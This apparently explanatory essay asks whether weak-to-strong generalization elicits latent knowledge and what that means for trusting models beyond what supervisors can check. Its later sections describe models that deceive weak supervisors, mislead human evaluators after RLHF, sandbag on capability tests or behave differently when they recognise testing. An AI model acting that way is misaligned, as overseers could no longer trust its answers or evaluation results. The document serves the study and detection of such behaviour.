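Without correct labels, researchers can't train a ceiling model, calculate PGR or sort questions into the four cells. They may still be able to measure the student's gain over the supervisor, because questions on which the two agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy, and when they disagree on a two-choice question, exactly one of them is right.

In the plant task, the student and supervisor disagree on 260 of the 1,000 questions, and experts can check a random 100 of these. If the student is right on 77 and the supervisor on 23, the estimated gain is 26% × (0.77 − 0.23), or 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This check requires a tenth as many expert judgments as checking the whole test, but it doesn't measure either model's accuracy, because both could be wrong on many of the questions they agree on.

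Without knowing the correct answers, researchers can check whether a student trained on shuffled labels, or one from an early checkpoint, gives the same answers as the main student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures agreement as the probability that two models would choose the same answer if each sampled from its own answer probabilities. But correcting this measure for chance agreement requires an estimate of each model's accuracy.

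If experts can't judge even the disagreements, the remaining option is to run the full set of tests on a similar task with known answers, such as questions about plants that experts can answer. The result is only indirect evidence about the original task, and it gets weaker as the tasks differ more.

### From results to a verdict

Researchers should decide in advance what would count as no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful design for detecting changes in a model's behavior. The design compares two samples from the same model to measure noise, includes cases with a known effect, and sets in advance the largest difference that still counts as equivalence.

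In the plant task, researchers might count scores within 3 points of each other as equivalent. The student trained on shuffled labels scored 1 point below the few-shot baseline, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true difference could be from −4 to +2. Because that range extends below −3, the two scores don't qualify as equivalent, but the result excludes a gain of more than 2 points from training on shuffled labels.

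| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The student's lead over its supervisor is within the margin of error | No established gain to explain |
| Shuffled labels produce most of the improvement over the untrained student | Mostly an effect of training itself, which may have elicited existing abilities |
| The gain depends on relevant pretraining, takes few bits and extends to independent facts | Elicitation |
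| A student without relevant pretraining catches up, given enough labels, even when the supervisor's errors are systematic | Teaching |
| The gain is large with random errors, disappears with systematic ones and doesn't need relevant pretraining | Error averaging |
| Over many runs, students beat ceiling models on questions the supervisor gets right, and a supervisor with different knowledge changes which questions these are | Complementary knowledge contributes |
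| Different kinds of question consistently give different results | Mixed, with a separate verdict for each kind |
| Tests conflict on the same kind of question, the margins allow opposite conclusions, or a method fails on a case with a known answer | Undetermined |

The plant task gets a mixed verdict. The evidence supports elicitation for isolated facts. For the rules, the student needed both its pretraining and a lot of information from the labels, and the tests don't show how much of each rule it already knew or how much error averaging helped. It would be wrong to report that the student "knew the answers all along" or that weak supervision "recovered 64% of its latent knowledge". The evidence would support a claim like this:

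A student trained on labels that were 62% accurate was 76% accurate, a gain of 14 points (95% range 11 to 17). On isolated facts, the labels elicited knowledge the student had from pretraining. On questions that follow general rules, the student relied on pretraining but also learned substantial information from the labels, and it is undetermined how much elicitation, teaching and error averaging each contributed. There was no clear evidence of complementary knowledge. These findings apply to one pretrained model, one supervisor and this set of questions.

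## What the answer implies for trust

The student in the plant example is right 76% of the time, and researchers know this only because they have the answers. If weak training elicited its knowledge, the argument for also trusting it on questions whose answers nobody has rests on four premises:

1. Before weak training, the student had information about the right answers.
2. Weak training made its answers depend on that information.
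3. The information is accurate.
4. All of this also holds for questions that nobody can check.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument only a 66% chance.

### Testing the premises

Prompts and probes can show that the student had relevant information, at least for the kinds of question researchers tried. Tests on early checkpoints and on students pretrained on filtered data can show that the gain depends on pretraining, but not on which part. A student that has learned what is true about plants has probably also learned what people believe about them, so the gain could depend on either.

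Latent knowledge can be wrong, so eliciting it doesn't guarantee accurate answers. In the plant task, the student still got 31% of the isolated facts wrong after elicitation. Some of these errors may come from the pretraining text. If most books list a Kenyan species as native to Chile, better elicitation will make the student answer "Chile" more reliably.

Nobody can test the fourth premise directly. If experts check 300 of the student's answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions like these is below about 1%. But if they could check only the easier questions, this is weak evidence about the harder ones, and results from studies of easy-to-hard generalization differ on how much of the accuracy carries over.

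Mallen and colleagues describe sandwiching, an approach that tests the premise on a smaller scale. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts then score the result. Success would show that the supervision method can make up for the supervisors' lack of expertise, but applying it to a model that knows more than any expert would still be an extrapolation.

### What each explanation would justify

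| Source of the gain | Where the student can be more reliable than its supervisor | Errors to expect | What people can audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Where its own knowledge is accurate and the labels led it to use that knowledge | Mistakes in pretraining text; popular beliefs in place of true answers | The model before weak training; questions on which most people are wrong |
| Teaching | Where the rule it learned applies | The supervisor's consistent mistakes; rules that fit the labels but fail elsewhere | The labels; answers just outside the range they cover |
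| Error averaging | On kinds of question the supervisor usually gets right | The supervisor's most common answer, where that answer is wrong | A sample of weak labels of each kind |
| Complementary knowledge | Where either model knows the answer and the student follows the right one | Mistakes both models make; following the wrong one | Questions on which the two disagree |

Error averaging is the easiest to audit because people don't need to look inside the student. If experts check 100 labels of one kind and find 70 correct, the supervisor is almost certainly right about most labels of that kind. Where the supervisor only guesses, averaging gives no reason to trust the student.

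When the student and its weak supervisor each know things the other doesn't, the student can improve a lot and still be unreliable, because the two models' agreement is misleading on questions that both get wrong.

Elicitation is the most promising option for questions beyond the supervisor's competence, but it is also the hardest to audit, because the result depends on which of the student's many concepts the labels elicited.

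### Reporting the truth or predicting what people would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem two years before the OpenAI experiments. Its example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good.

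Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look as if the diamond were still there, but to predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is getting that information out of the predictor.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training:

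- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the position that contains the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

When a plan makes the camera footage misleading, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Extra cameras might help for a while, but a capable enough system could find plans that make their footage misleading too.

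Mistakes in the training answers favor the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong because the video misleads them. A translator that matches 99% of the labels needs about 800 bits to encode them all, whereas a perfect simulator of those people needs none. Even 10 mistakes give the simulator an advantage of about 110 bits. If the model learned in pretraining to predict what people think, a few bits might be enough to elicit that ability.

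Both reporters therefore draw on latent knowledge, so elicitation alone doesn't establish that a reporter is honest. Most of the tests in the plant example would give the same result for either. A student that predicts human opinion also needs few labels, depends on pretraining, and improves on facts that were not in its labels, since it can predict what people believe about those too.

Questions that most people get wrong can help distinguish a student model that reports the truth from one that predicts what people would say. Suppose two students each get 95% of ordinary questions right. On 200 questions that experts have settled but the public usually gets wrong, one scores 85% and the other 20%. The student that scored 20% is probably predicting popular opinion. The one that scored 85% might be reporting the truth, or it might be predicting what experts would say, in which case it would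 fail on questions that experts get wrong.

Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty (reporting what one believes) from truthfulness (saying what is true) in a footnote. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical theory on the same distinction in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable. They prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, which makes rewarding true answers look promising.

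Their next two theorems are less encouraging. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that earns the most reward under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that predicts the evaluator. In their example, an engineer correctly labels a set of programs as working or broken. A model trained on those labels could learn to predict either which programs work or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only for programs whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

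These theorems concern training that selects models only by their behavior, so they don't rule out methods that inspect a model's internals, or training that happens to favor honest answers. The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the model earns the most reward possible, but weakly trained students often beat their supervisors because they fit the labels imperfectly. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which makes honesty easier to define than it may be in practice.

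Burns and colleagues also had the human simulator in mind when they worried that future models might imitate people too well, a problem they call imitation saliency. Their own student models, by contrast, may never have learned features useful for predicting a small model's mistakes. Because of this and pretraining leakage, a high PGR between two current models may overstate how well people could supervise a much stronger one.

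### Misleading a weak supervisor

A student might also behave well where its supervisor can judge it and badly where the supervisor can't. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They looked for it by giving students two conflicting goals. A weak model's labels taught the student to prefer the more harmless of two chatbot replies. In one version, training also rewarded the student for harmful predictions. In another, it included 4,000 examples of choosing the more helpful reply.

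They then counted the test questions that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these questions on which a strong model trained on correct labels was confident of the right answer but the weak model was not. With the harmlessness labels used to train a reward model, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores rose as the gap between the models grew.

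A positive score doesn't by itself show that the student targets questions its supervisor can't answer. If 30% of test questions are of this kind and the conflict causes wrong answers at random, the score will be 0.3. Yang and colleagues reply that chance alone doesn't explain the trend, because the score rose faster than the share of such questions.

But the training objective could also produce this pattern. In the version that rewards harmful predictions, suppose the student currently favors the harmful reply, and let w be the probability the weak label gives to the harmless one. With the reward strength used in the main experiments, the two training terms balance when the student's own probability is

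w / 1.5

If w is 0.6, the balance is at 0.4, so the student keeps favoring the harmful reply. If w is 0.9, the balance would be at 0.6, so training pushes the student past 0.5, where the reward for harmful predictions stops, and then toward 0.9. The dividing line is w = 0.75, and the researchers say the weak model doesn't know the answer below that same value. Harmful predictions can therefore persist where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student represents nothing about its supervisor.

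This calculation covers only one version of the experiment, but the effect also appeared when students learned only which reply the weak model preferred, not the probability it assigned. Training only on the weak model's correct and confident labels didn't reduce the effect. That could mean students can work out what the weak model doesn't know, as the researchers suggest, or that those labels didn't constrain students on the remaining questions. The effect shrank somewhat when the weak model trained an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one.

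The researchers found a similar pattern without any conflicting goal, but they acknowledge that the weak model's wrong labels could explain it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes the original finding as overfitting to noisy labels. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive, and the experiments didn't test for one.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that doesn't need a ceiling model. It is the share of the student's errors that the student made confidently while the weak model was unsure. This share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across eight combinations of dataset and training method, and it tended to be higher when the student's confidence scores varied more (rank correlation 0.93).

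Part of that correlation is built in, since a student whose scores all stay near 50% can't be confidently wrong. The change in ranking between datasets is more informative. When the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning, the figure on one dataset was 45.7% if the weak model was also trained that way and 1.9% if it was trained with supervised fine-tuning. On the other dataset, the figures were 7.3% and 16.2%. Where a student makes confident errors evidently depends on the supervisor and the data as well as on the student. Osooli and colleagues call these results exploratory.

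The evidence about human supervisors is more direct, but it is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program it had written. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a stand-in for it, people approved more of the model's outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for stories and 18.3 for programs.

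Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reply in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that software errors probably caused much of this. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the model that assigned the rewards received no story at all. When they fixed these problems in one of the three setups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

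The original experiment often failed the first premise of the trust argument because the model didn't have the information it needed to be right. Training could then reward it only for sounding right. The result is still a warning for weak supervision, since people often won't know whether a model has the information needed to answer their question.

Wen and colleagues also found that a method for reading a model's activations did no better than chance on their models, although it had detected planted misbehavior almost perfectly. If a model never saw the relevant part of a story, the method would have had little to detect. The quirky models built by Mallen and colleagues did have the relevant knowledge, and a method trained only on easy questions from truthful contexts distinguished truthful from untruthful contexts with an AUROC of 0.95. Both results suggest testing an audit method on failures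 that nobody planted before relying on it.

### Dangerous abilities and low scores

Developers want a dangerous ability to be absent rather than latent, but a low test score may not show that it is absent. If the ability is latent, someone may be able to bring it out with little effort. A single example was often enough to recover most of a password-locked model's hidden coding ability.

Even without training, someone who can recognize success may get it by making far more attempts than the testers did.

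A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried at least as hard as anyone else would to draw out the model's abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats capability testing as an attempt to find an upper limit on what a model might do once people use it. It also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Fine-tuning on a small number of good answers may remove sandbagging, because learning to stop holding back is a simple change.

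That argument has gaps. If testers have ten dangerous tasks and train on five, the model might hold back only on one of the five they left out. Human examples may not show the model's best strategy, and people may be unable to recognize a superhuman answer as good. However, testers can notice a model holding back on a few tasks if it does unexpectedly badly on them compared with tasks of similar difficulty, and ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit if the model holds back on many.

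If people fail to elicit a useful ability from a model, they lose a benefit, but if they fail to elicit a dangerous one, they may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Removing the relevant text before pretraining gives them better reason to think it is safe than failed elicitation does, because the ability is then more likely to be absent than hidden, though someone with the right data could still teach it.

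### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these inferences assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it can tell the two apart, its score may describe only how it behaves in tests. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. If it can't recognize them as tests, its rate of misbehavior in similar situations is probably below 0.3%. If it recognized 950 of them, only 50 are informative, and that limit rises to about 6%. The 50 it failed to recognize may also be unusual.

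The 2026 theorems of Friedl and colleagues address a general form of this problem, in which two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training, so good behavior there can't show which goal the model has. For example, a model that recognized tests could behave differently outside them. The theorems don't show how often real models do this, and a model may mention that it is being tested without changing its behavior.

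Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with people who may be exaggerating an illness. In 1975, Loren Pankratz and colleagues described a method for testing patients who claimed to be deaf, using questions with two possible answers. The same method works for memory. Suppose a patient who reports severe memory loss sees 50 pictures and then has to pick each one out of a pair. Someone with no memory of the pictures should get about 25 right. A score of 15 or lower would happen by chance only about once in 300 tests, so a patient who scores that low very likely recognized many of the pictures and chose the wrong ones on purpose.

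A model that gets only 30 of 100 balanced yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would get about 50, has information about the answers. That doesn't establish that the model is concealing them, because it may have swapped the two labels or learned a false rule. A student model that predicts popular opinion would also score below chance on questions that most people get wrong. Repeating the test with different wording and answer labels can help rule out some of these explanations.

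A score at chance is much less informative than one below chance. Anyone who wants to appear ignorant can answer at random, and most people who exaggerate memory problems don't score below chance. So clinicians also compare patients with people known to have memory problems. On the 50-question Test of Memory Malingering, a score below 45 raises suspicion because most people with genuine memory problems do better. Researchers could compare a model with less capable models, and look for easy questions that it misses while answering harder ones correctly.

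### The best cases for optimism and skepticism

Optimists can point out that a capable model needs an accurate picture of the world to make good predictions, and that it may be simpler to report that picture than to also work out what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer honestly on hard ones, and they saw many untried approaches. In experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and probes on quirky models usually matched the truth even when the models' answers were false.

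Weak supervision does not have to be perfect to be useful. Mallen and colleagues note that a method for reading a model's knowledge can help even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different errors. If a student and a probe each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently, they are wrong only about 1% of the time when they agree. Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision could produce reliable safety classifiers, which could then help align more capable models.

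Skeptics can reply that all of these results come from questions that somebody could check. On such questions, a model that reports the truth can look identical to one that predicts its evaluators. More capable models could make the problem worse, because they are better at predicting people, and human mistakes are often consistent enough to learn. A second check may also lose the independence that makes it valuable, since a student and a probe on its activations can share the same false belief.

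The skeptics have the stronger case on questions that nobody can check. The evidence supports relying on a student model, with regular spot checks, for questions much like those it has answered correctly, but not yet relying on its unchecked answers when a mistake could do serious harm.

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have answers later. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed Neptune in 1846. Researchers could record a student's answers about experiments not yet run, together with experts' predictions, and score both when the results arrive. If the student was often right where the experts were wrong, predicting expert opinion could not explain its success.
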